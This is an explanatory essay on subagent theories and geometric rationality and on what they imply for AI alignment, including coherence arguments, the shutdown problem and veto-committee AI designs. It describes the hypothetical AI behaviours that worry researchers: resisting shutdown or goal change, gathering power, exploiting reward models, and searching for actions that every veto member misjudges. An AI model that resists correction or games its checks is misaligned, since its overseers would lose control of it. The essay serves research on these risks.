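# What subagent theories and geometric rationality imply for AI alignment

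## What do subagent theories and geometric rationality claim?

Decision theory studies how an agent, anything that can deliberate and act, should choose given what it believes and wants. The standard answer is to maximize expected utility. The agent gives every outcome a numerical score, weights each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the weighted scores for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Subagent theories and geometric rationality each change part of that answer. Both come from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans intend. Subagent theories describe an agent as several parts with their own goals, which must agree, bargain or trade before the whole can act. Geometric rationality is a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant to use geometric averages in places where the standard theory uses arithmetic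 ones, especially when one mind or group has several values.

### The standard theory and its four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to explain where utility numbers come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, and a scale with Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 describes the same traveller equally well. For the same reason, two people's utilities have no common unit. An option with utility 3/4 could delight one person and barely please another.

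In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this scheme. They needed four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or counts them as exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Nothing is so bad that the agent would refuse even a tiny chance of it.
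- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after someone mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which makes it an expected-utility maximizer. Subagent theories give up completeness, and geometric rationality gives up independence. Both keep transitivity, which has the simplest defence. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a small fee for each trade from A to B, B to C and C back to A, and can be charged again each time the cycle repeats, which is why decision theorists call such a person a money pump.

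Both disputed axioms had critics long before alignment researchers took an interest. Completeness requires people to be able to compare any two options, including the encyclopedia entry's example of a world where two more people learn to read and one where two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require this. The standard problem case for independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, most people would take a certain $2,400 over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Independence rules out this switch, because the 66 tickets pay the same under either option in both choices.

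But *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends all the axioms, including these two, by constructing trades that leave anyone who violates an axiom worse off by their own preferences.

### Committees with vetoes

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, came to subagents through a puzzle about finance, as he recalled in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, nobody can reliably take money from financial markets. According to various coherence theorems, a system that trades without ever throwing away money must act as if it maximized a utility function. Together, these claims imply that markets should have a utility function, but in general they don't, which economists already called the nonexistence of a representative agent.

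Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) traces a market's incomplete preferences to a hidden state, the distribution of wealth among its traders. That distribution shifts as the market moves. Two markets that reach the same prices by different routes can therefore hold different portfolios, because different traders have become rich. Traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between two distributions and stays with the one it has.

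The same thing happens in a much smaller group. Suppose two friends, David and John, share a pizza and will swap it for another only if both want to. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives them these utilities (the original example also has a worst and a best option, on which the friends agree):

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
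| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. If they have mushroom, John vetoes switching to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes switching to mushroom. The same happens between anchovy and pepperoni. The pair is a veto committee, a composite agent that leaves the status quo only if every member accepts the change, and its preferences are incomplete.

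The committee has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but it doesn't regard them as equally good. If it did, it would also regard mushroom and pepperoni as equally good, yet it prefers pepperoni. So no single utility function fits its preferences. The committee also behaves differently from an indifferent agent, which will swap back and forth as long as swapping is free, because the committee will keep the topping it has.

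The money pump described above doesn't work on the committee, because its preferences are not circular. One could still rank all the options by choosing an arbitrary order for the pairs the committee does not rank. Wentworth calls the result a weak utility function, but he thinks it misdescribes the committee because it treats the missing preferences as if they existed but were hidden, when the committee really does want to keep what it has.

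*Why Subagents?* then generalizes the example to show that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match the joint choices of some committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto. The idea of the proof is to place the options in a space with one dimension per member, so that B beats A exactly when B is further along in every dimension. The smallest number of dimensions that works, called the order dimension, is also the size of the smallest possible committee. For the toppings it is two. Infinitely many options may need infinitely many members. Wentworth also hypothesized that humans, whose choices often depend on how they got where they are, behave roughly like such committees.

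Economists already had a similar result. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a 2001 working paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, drops completeness but keeps the other standard axioms. It shows that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, a set of utility functions can then represent the agent, which counts one lottery as at least as good as another when every function in the set agrees. This theorem covers lotteries, whereas Wentworth's covers only outcomes without uncertainty, and he called extending his argument to uncertainty a wide-open problem. Wentworth added the interpretation of a preference gap as a tendency to stay in the current state, and the link to hidden state. He has since retracted part of the claim, and he and Lorell argue that the subagents would do better to sign contracts that fill the gaps.

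### Averages that multiply

A veto rule determines which changes a group will accept, but it does not pick one when every member prefers several options to the status quo and the members disagree about which is best. Bargaining is another way for a composite agent to make decisions, and it leads to Garrabrant's theory.

The geometric expectation replaces the sum in an ordinary average with a product. Raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply:

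G = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · …

The geometric average equals the exponential of the expected logarithm. For a bet with equal chances of 160 and 40, the arithmetic average is 100, while the geometric average is √(160 × 40) = 80. Low values pull the geometric average down sharply, and a single possible outcome of zero makes it zero however good the others are.

The 80 matters in practice when gains compound. Someone who stakes all their money on this bet each round multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.4. If they start with 100, they hold 64 after one win and one loss, the same as after two rounds at a factor of 0.8.

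In November 2022 Garrabrant, in *Geometric Rationality*, gave that name to a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of natural features of the world or the self. He counts Nash bargaining among them, along with Thompson sampling (trying each action as often as you believe it to be the best one). The definition that matters most for alignment appeared on 27 November 2022, when Garrabrant published a post titled *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, VNM standing for von Neumann and Morgenstern. It starts from a collection of utility functions, each with a weight and each with values in a bounded range such as 0 to 1. To score a lottery, first work out its ordinary expected utility under each function separately. Then take the weighted geometric mean of those results. For two functions of equal weight:

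score = √(E[U₁] × E[U₂])

A preference ordering is geometrically rational if some such collection of utility functions reproduces it. He offered this definition only for that post and did not think it good enough for general use. If the collection holds only one utility function, the geometric mean has no effect and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so geometric rationality is a looser standard than expected-utility maximization.

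An agent that maximizes the geometric mean of two expected utilities can strictly prefer a coin flip to both of its possible results. Suppose option A gives the two utility functions values of (1, 0) and option B gives them (0, 1). Each option scores √(1 × 0) = 0. An even coin flip between A and B gives each function an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. No expected-utility maximizer can have this preference, because an ordinary average never exceeds the largest of the values averaged. The preference violates the independence axiom. A and B are equally good to the agent, so independence requires that they stay equally good when a half chance of B is mixed into each. But mixing B with B gives B, which scores 0, and mixing A with B gives the coin flip, which scores 0.5.

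Garrabrant illustrates the same break with a married couple. Suppose Alice rates Atlanta 0.8, and Boston and California 0.4 each, while Bob rates Atlanta 0.3, Boston 0.7 and California 1. If they choose between Atlanta and Boston by the geometric mean of their ratings, they choose Boston (0.53 against 0.49). Now suppose Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job that would take them both to California, and they must settle in advance where to go if it falls through. With Atlanta as the back-up, Alice expects 0.48 and Bob 0.86, for a score of 0.64. With Boston, they expect 0.40 and 0.94, for a score of 0.61. They therefore choose Atlanta, which Alice prefers, because Bob already expects to do so well from the likely move to California.

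If the job falls through, a stranger could try to exploit the couple by offering, for a penny, to swap Atlanta for Boston, which they would have chosen had California never come up. On Garrabrant's account, they decline and stick to their plan, since Bob has had his share in the worlds where the job came through. That is a coherent way to live, but it makes a present decision depend on possibilities that never happened, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to attacking that kind of resoluteness. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* supports the couple on one point, that rejecting independence does not by itself entail inconsistency.

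Another response is to redescribe the outcomes. If "Atlanta after a lost job" counts as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", a single utility function can rank everything without violating independence. But the axiom then rules out very little, because almost any behaviour satisfies it when outcomes are divided finely enough.

### Three uses of the logarithm

Because the geometric average is a logarithm in disguise, three separate ideas tend to run together.

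An agent with logarithmic utility in resources values each extra unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Its utility function is curved, but it still satisfies all four axioms as long as it never faces total ruin, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity. The best-known use of this objective is Kelly betting, which means choosing stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

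An agent that maximizes a geometric average over chance outcomes is usually also an expected-utility maximizer. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose an agent maximizes the geometric expectation of some positive quantity V. Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking of options, so the agent also maximizes the expected value of ln V, which can be treated as its utility. The same holds for harmonic averages and a large family of others. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* accepts the mathematical equivalence but rightly warns against using "geometric averaging" and "logarithmic utility" interchangeably. If V is dollars, the agent simply has logarithmic utility in money. If V is already a utility measured by the lottery method, averaging it geometrically contradicts the measurement.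 Bangkok was assigned a utility of 3/4 because it was judged exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of utility 1 and a 1/4 chance of utility 0, but the geometric average of that lottery is 0.

A geometric average over values or people is the one that breaks independence, and only in combination with an ordinary average over chance. The coin-flip case shows this. Here are the scores when two people want opposite options:

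| Average over people | Average over chance | Option A | Option B | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | Geometric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When both levels use the same kind of average, they combine into one average over pairs of person and outcome, and the coin flip has no advantage. This pattern doesn't depend on the zeros. If they are replaced with 0.1, the scores in the middle row all become 0.32, while those in the bottom row become 0.32, 0.32 and 0.55. Most agents described as "geometric" or "logarithmic" still fit expected utility theory, so a claim that one doesn't needs checking against this table.

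### Nash bargaining

Garrabrant's mixed form is close to Nash bargaining, an older idea from economics. In Nash bargaining, each party has a fallback point, which is what it gets if the parties don't agree. The parties first discard any option that leaves someone below their fallback. Without this step, two losses would multiply into a false gain. They then choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If every fallback is zero and the weights are equal, this is Garrabrant's rule, since taking a root of the product does not change which option ranks highest. Unequal weights enter as exponents on the gains.

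Multiplying utilities instead of adding them solves the problem of units. In Alice and Bob's choice between Atlanta and Boston, with fallbacks at zero, adding their utilities gives a tie at 1.1. If Alice's utility is measured on a scale ten times larger, which by the holiday argument is equally legitimate, Atlanta wins 8.3 to 4.7. If Bob's is rescaled instead, Boston wins 7.4 to 3.8. The products are 0.24 for Atlanta and 0.28 for Boston, and rescaling either person's utility multiplies both products by ten, so Boston stays ahead.

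The product can't be calculated without a fallback for each person. If Alice could get 0.3 on her own and Bob nothing, her gains shrink to 0.5 in Atlanta and 0.1 in Boston. The products become 0.15 and 0.07, so the couple moves to Atlanta. A strong fallback gives its owner more influence over the agreement, whether or not they deserve it.

### Why alignment researchers took this up

Alignment researchers have found four uses for these ideas. One is to design AI as a veto committee, which stays put unless every part accepts a change. Such a system might be slower to do something drastic. Gaps in its preferences might also help with the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. Elliot Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences for this purpose.

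Bargaining is one way to combine interests when an AI serves several people or is unsure which values are right. Nash's rule needs no common unit for comparing interests, and it gives something to every party with any weight if there is an agreement that gives everyone something.

Another hope is that maximizing a geometric mean would give an AI milder objectives. The geometric mean approaches zero when any one value does, so the AI would have less reason to sacrifice everything else for a single goal. Logarithmic objectives in general may not have this effect, since many of them are forms of ordinary expected utility.

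The remaining use is to reinterpret coherence arguments, which researchers have long used to predict what advanced AI will be like. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales describes the prediction that artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. That prediction needs another premise if an agent can have gaps in its preferences, or a taste for fair coin flips, without others being able to drain its resources.

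## Must a capable AI be an expected-utility maximizer?

Much of the older case for expecting danger from advanced AI rests on a coherence argument, which tries to predict how an AI will behave from its competence alone. The full argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable agent avoids dominated choices, meaning choices that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
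2. An agent that avoids dominated choices behaves as an expected-utility maximizer.
3. An expected-utility maximizer pursues some goal without limit, and gathers power and resources along the way.
4. Such an agent resists attempts to switch it off or change its goal, since either would lower its expected score.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) traces the link between dominated choices and expected utility to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who claimed in 2007 to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done most to spread the argument, has compared the relevant theorems to spotlights that all shine on one mathematical structure. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes the conclusion people usually draw, that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently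 acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Few people dispute that capable agents avoid throwing things away. The trouble starts with what is supposed to follow from it.

### What the theorems cover

Thornley went through the results that alignment writers call coherence theorems and looked up what each one establishes.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
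| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms maximize expected utility | They don't mention dominated choices |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
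| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that rules nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable AI must maximize expected utility, but it doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences. Omohundro's derivation doesn't cover them either, because he wrongly assumed that the absence of cycles guarantees a full ranking.

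A money-pump argument might supply the missing step if preferential gaps alone led agents into losses. Thornley distinguishes gaps from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot has a dollar added. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album probably still can't when the egg comes with a dollar.

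The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a trap for agents like this. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers the album for both, and the agent may accept because it has no preference either way. The dealer then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar.

But the agent's preferences never required it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

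The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose that at the second trade the rule forbade one option because it was worse than the original holding, and the only other option was worse than the forbidden one. By transitivity, both options would be worse than the original holding, so an agent that saw this coming would never have made the first trade.

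Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences force it to take a loss. The argument relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson defends a claim about what rationality requires, but predicting how AI systems will behave takes a different claim, that capable systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. Thornley sees little reason to expect that, since remembering those options protects the systems from such losses without making them give up anything they prefer.

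### Replies to Thornley

Some of the replies disputed the wording. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the theorems are real theorems about coherence and that hardly anyone had claimed every powerful AI must fit them perfectly. His objection to the title is reasonable. Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer will choose a dominated strategy in at least some situation. None of the cited theorems implies this weaker claim.

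Habryka also wanted a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't look very dumb. Yudkowsky pressed harder for such an example. He first proposed swapping an agent's unranked goods in whichever direction completed a cycle, since an agent without a preference shouldn't object, but Thornley's rule blocks this. He then asked for an agent that steers the future, cannot be described as a maximizer and still doesn't lose. One commenter offered an agent that follows Thornley's rule and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. Another suggested a system trained to detect unfamiliar situations and do nothing in them, but both suggestions are sketches. Thornley said he was working on an example, and his 2024 shutdown proposal, which a later section examines, provides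 one on paper.

Yudkowsky's remark that an agent is also dominated when it passes up free money is a stronger objection, at least to the veto committee. Suppose the committee starts with only the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Because it only trades up, it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. Thornley raises this against Wentworth's rule, but Thornley's own rule, read literally, doesn't help either, because an owner who keeps the egg has not yet turned anything down. To avoid this loss, the agent must compare whole plans and reject any plan that ends worse than another one open to it. Sami Petersen's proofs, discussed later with the question of whether subagents merge, concern agents that plan this way.

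Thornley also had to narrow the rule to deal with luck. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $50 for a better gamble and wins only $10. If someone then offers $49 for the winnings, it should accept, but the original rule forbids that because $49 is worse than the $50 it refused. The amended rule applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, argued that the rule makes the agent's preferences look complete from the outside. Once it has chosen the album over the egg, it will refuse the egg minus a dollar, as if it had always preferred the album, and each such choice settles more of its behaviour. Thornley conceded that after a sufficiently wide variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen. A long-lived AI under this rule could therefore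 end up resembling a maximizer whose utility function depends on the order in which it met its options.

In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent possible, without understanding agents precisely, will probably get something very close to an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley said this could well be right. He mainly wanted to deny that the threat of exploitation would drive a powerful non-maximizer, once built, to turn itself into a maximizer.

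### The couple and the lost job

Independence is the other disputed axiom. Garrabrant's test case is a couple, Alice and Bob, who stick with Atlanta when a job in California falls through and turn down a stranger's offer of Boston.

Garrabrant calls this being updateless, because the couple do not fully update on the news that California is no longer an option. He applies the same reasoning to a couple who accepted the job without thinking about a back-up, then lost the offer overnight. They could ask what they would have agreed to do if they had considered losing the offer, and move to Atlanta.

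*On The Independence Axiom* explains why such a couple can keep their money. In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if an agent carries out the plans it makes and, at every point, chooses by looking only at what is still possible. To take the couple's money, a stranger has to sell them Atlanta as the back-up before the answer arrives and then sell them Boston afterwards. A couple who carry out their plans but also consider lost possibilities will refuse the second sale. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 as a theory of resolute choice.

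Hammond's second condition closely resembles Gustafsson's separability principle, so the money pumps for completeness and independence share a weakness. Both work only against an agent that ignores its past when it chooses. An AI that takes its history into account can violate either axiom without being exploited. Whether a trained AI would behave this way is an empirical question. One reason it might is that agents who keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them can make deals that others can't. For example, a driver who can read faces will give a stranded traveller a lift only if the traveller really will pay once he is safe in town.

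Readers of Garrabrant's post attacked the example in three ways. The first was to redescribe the outcomes, giving the couple one utility function that depends on whether the job offer came. But this doesn't reproduce the couple's choices. With the ratings from the previous section, they choose Atlanta as the back-up only if the chance of the job was above one in seven. At a 10 percent chance they choose Boston. A utility function over cities and offers gives the same answer whatever the chance was, because the offer failed to arrive either way. To match the couple, it would need to include how likely the offer once was. The reader who proposed the redescription thought this dependence on earlier probabilities was the flaw in geometric rationality, because what you care about shouldn't change with your beliefs. Redescribing the outcomes therefore doesn't settle whether preferences may depend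 on earlier probabilities.

Another reader pointed out that the couple could buy insurance from each other. Moving to Boston instead of Atlanta lowers Alice's utility by 0.4 on her scale and raises Bob's by 0.4 on his. Suppose Bob can compensate Alice in a way that lowers his utility by 0.3 and raises hers by 0.5. Boston with compensation then gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.4, while Atlanta gives them 0.8 and 0.3, so both prefer Boston. Garrabrant agrees that the two should maximize the sum if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but says he chose a house move because it is too big a decision for compensation to be obviously possible. His example therefore applies to agents whose parts can't compensate each other, and it weakens as compensation gets easier.

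The last objection uses a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose every member of a group satisfies the four axioms, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The objector concluded that Alice and Bob's rule is a mechanism for reaching decisions and shouldn't count as a preference. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, since Garrabrant thinks a single person balances different values in the same way the couple does.

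Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the couple obeys independence, so it can't settle whether they should. It does show a drawback of obeying, because a couple that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities has no reason to favour Alice in one world because Bob did well in another.

Expected-utility maximizers can have reasons to violate independence. For example, one AI might want at least 60 percent of the universe made into paperclips, while another wants at least 60 percent made into staples. If they merge into a single AI that adds up their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a merged AI that gives each goal an even chance, but strictly preferring that coin flip to pursuing either goal outright violates independence. A reader of Garrabrant's post pointed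 out that the two AIs can flip a coin they both trust and then build an ordinary maximizer for the winner's goal, so the violation lasts only until the coin lands.

### A utility function for every behaviour

A capable AI could be an expected-utility maximizer and still be harmless. A robot that does nothing but twitch, for example, perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to any history of the world in which it twitches on schedule and 0 to every other history. Almost any behaviour fits some utility function in this way. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose argument Grace answers, concluded that the theorems alone don't entail goal-directed behaviour.

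Thornley used the same fact against a commenter who wanted to judge agents by their behaviour alone. An agent might pay to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. We can't predict whether it will stop without first specifying what its preferences are about.

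Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) handles this by fixing in advance what the preferences are about. It uses a small deterministic world, in which the current state and action determine the next state, and considers values over only the state at one final time, so the robot's twitching before then adds no value. Under that restriction, behaviour can be inconsistent. Suppose an agent steers towards final state X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point steers towards Y when it could have reached X. No ranking of final states fits both choices unless it ranks X and Y as equal.

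The theorem is thus informative only with an added assumption about what the AI cares about, and that assumption does not follow from the theorem. Even an AI that cares about final states need not pursue them without limit. An AI whose only aim is to win one chess game by noon is an expected-utility maximizer, and after noon it has nothing left to gain. The worrying prediction holds only if the AI's goals are broad, long-lasting and hard to satisfy.

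### Selection by training and competition

The broader idea, which alignment researchers call the convergent rationality thesis, is that as AI systems become more capable, they tend to become more rational, in the sense of planning actions for their consequences. It doesn't depend on any theorem, and people who reject the coherence argument can still believe it. Shah thinks AI systems will probably become competently goal-directed, because people have goals, will use AI to achieve them, and know how to build goal-directed systems. Grace holds that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directedness. The idea is that a reasonable creature will stop losing things for nothing once it notices. But she allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose.

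Training might also produce planners unintentionally. For a complicated enough task, the simplest solution a learning algorithm can find may be a process that searches for plans to solve it. Researchers call such a process an inner optimizer, and many who worry about convergent rationality consider this possibility the best argument for it.

Ordinary image classifiers provide some informal evidence against the strong version. A classifier that cared about accuracy above everything would have reason to tamper with its test data, for instance by making every picture a cat. In one machine-learning researcher's experience, classifiers trained by standard methods don't seem to do this even when they have the chance. They get better at classifying but don't start planning. This is weak evidence about systems trained to act over long periods, because planning directly improves their performance.

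Competition is another reason to expect maximizers. Other agents will look for weaknesses, and a system that loses resources to them will be outcompeted by one that doesn't. Thornley's rule answers this in principle, but it requires the agent to remember what it turned down and foresee what others will offer. He has since said he is less convinced that advanced AIs will know their trades in advance. This doubt strengthens the case for transitive preferences, since an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C can end up worse off when it gets offers it didn't foresee. It doesn't strengthen the case for complete preferences in the same way, because unforeseen offers can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off.

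If convergent rationality has even a modest chance of being true, a safety plan that would fail if it were true needs either strong evidence against it or a way to prevent the convergence.

### What the risk argument loses

Subagent theories and geometric rationality undermine the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or lose by its own standards. Anyone predicting that a gap in an AI's preferences will close, or that an AI that balances its values geometrically will be forced to change, needs evidence about how the AI was trained and what it remembers, because the threat of a money pump isn't enough.

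The two theories do not remove the other dangers. People may build maximizers on purpose, and training may produce them by accident. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be dangerous, and a later section discusses whether non-maximizers seek power. Gaps make an AI safer only if they are in the right places, such as between continuing to run and shutting down, or between leaving the world alone and changing it drastically. An AI that maximizes expected utility except when choosing between two equally harmless ice creams violates completeness, but for practical purposes it is still a maximizer.

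## Does giving each part of an AI a veto make it more cautious?

The most direct way to give an AI preference gaps where designers want them is to build it as a committee whose members can each veto a proposal. Vetoes make the AI act less often, but whether they make it safer depends mainly on what it does when a proposal fails and whether its members make the same mistakes.

The design works like this:

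1. The designer chooses the members. They can be utility functions, which judge the same predicted outcome by different values, or world models, which share one set of values but predict different outcomes.
2. The designer specifies the status quo, meaning what the AI does when no proposal passes.
3. Some process, usually a search for promising plans, proposes an action.
4. Each member compares the proposal with the status quo. The AI acts only if every member accepts.

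Giving vetoes to utility functions guards against different errors than giving them to world models. Suppose a farm's AI proposes spraying a field. A utility function that counts wildlife might veto the plan even if all the world models agree about where the spray will go. A world model might veto the plan because it predicts the spray will reach the river.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each member of a committee approves a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If the members err independently, the chance that all n of them approve is 0.9ⁿ for a good action and 0.2ⁿ for a bad one. If they always err together, a committee of any size behaves like one member.

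| Members | Good action passes | Bad action passes, independent errors | Bad action passes, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.00001% | 20% |

Ten independent members approve about one bad action in ten million, but they also block about two good actions in three. If a job has ten good steps and each needs a separate vote, they approve the whole job about once in 38,000 attempts. Voting once on the entire plan avoids this, but a long plan is harder to judge than a single step.

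If the members share even a few errors, most of the protection disappears. Suppose they make one common judgement in a tenth of cases and judge independently in the rest. A committee of four then approves 2.1 percent of bad actions and 68 percent of good ones. Expanding it to ten members reduces approval of bad actions only to 2.0 percent, while approval of good ones falls to 40 percent.

Requiring unanimity also blocks more good actions than is necessary to guard against random error. If the committee needs only eight approvals out of ten, and errors are independent, it passes 93 percent of good actions and about one bad action in 13,000. The case for a full veto is stronger when members hold different values, because the two outvoted members may be the only ones that value what the action would destroy.

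These figures are based on bad proposals arriving one at a time, but a capable AI searches for proposals that will pass. If it submits a million bad proposals to ten independent members, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent. The harder the AI searches, the more likely it is to find an action that every member misjudges.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Machine-learning researchers have built something close to a veto committee. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Training pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, including ones that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers can instead train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score each answer by the lowest score any of them gives,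 so that one low score is enough to steer training away from an answer.

Experiments in 2023 found that ensembles reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because the reward models tended to make similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members began to differ in the earliest stage of training did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage. This fits the arithmetic, since the benefit comes from the errors the members don't share.

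The parts of an AI can share errors because they were trained on the same data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people who compare answers usually have to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable. Someone who cares about both kindness and frankness may weigh them slightly differently each time, and so reverse an earlier choice without making a mistake. A reward model will treat the reversal as noise. Training ten reward models on the same forced choices won't reveal that the person couldn't rank the answers.

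*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more recent method, which combines whole generative models to address risks that no inspection would detect, even by a committee. The algorithm uses the probabilities that several models assign to possible outputs, and either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even though nobody knows which those are. Picking a model at random each time would not achieve this, because a single unsafe model could then contribute its own outputs.

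Unanimity lets a corrupted member block everything, so this approach relaxes it. But the safe models must still overlap enough in what they would produce for there to be a consensus to sample from. Kalai and colleagues prove that their sampler makes the best possible trade-off between worst-case risk and how often it abstains, so users who want less risk have to accept more abstentions. They tested it on artificial distributions and image generation, which are quite different from an agent taking a long series of actions, where abstaining may itself do harm.

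### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of status quo can matter more than the choice of members. Benavoli and colleagues use the example of an AI that handles refund requests for an online shop. It can refund the customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back so the shop can inspect it.

Suppose a committee of two members, each with a veto, runs this system. One member cares about the shop's money and the other cares about the customer. If the status quo is an immediate refund, the customer's member vetoes both inspection and refusal, so everyone who asks gets a refund, including people who lie. If the status quo is refusal, the money member vetoes both inspection and an immediate refund, since an inspection costs postage and may end in a refund. The members and their values are the same in both cases, but the different status quo leads to the opposite policy.

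The designer also has to say whether "doing nothing" means the present state of the world or the future that follows if the AI doesn't act. Suppose a committee controls a dam during a flood, and one member looks after the farms downstream. If that member compares opening the gates with present conditions, it vetoes the proposal because the fields will get wet. If it compares opening the gates with keeping them shut, it may accept, because the dam would otherwise overflow.

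Stopping altogether is not safer in general. An autopilot can safely switch off if a qualified pilot is there to take over, or if the aircraft has some other fail-safe. Handing the decision to a person works only if that person is available, competent and quick enough. When the status quo is already harmful, vetoing a change lets the harm continue, and any member that gains from the status quo can keep it in place.

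Other people can exploit the rule too. The pizza committee described earlier keeps whichever topping it has, so anyone who can replace its pizza once, without asking, decides which topping it keeps. An AI that guards a computer network's settings might treat an intruder's changes as the status quo as soon as the intruder makes them. The designer could prevent this by defining the status quo as the last settings a human approved, but the AI would then also undo useful emergency repairs.

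Sometimes the status quo doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose two patients need the only free hospital bed, and each of two members favours a different patient. Both members would rather fill the bed than leave it empty, so whichever patient is proposed first gets it, and the veto then prevents any later swap. The process that decides what to propose therefore determines who gets the bed.

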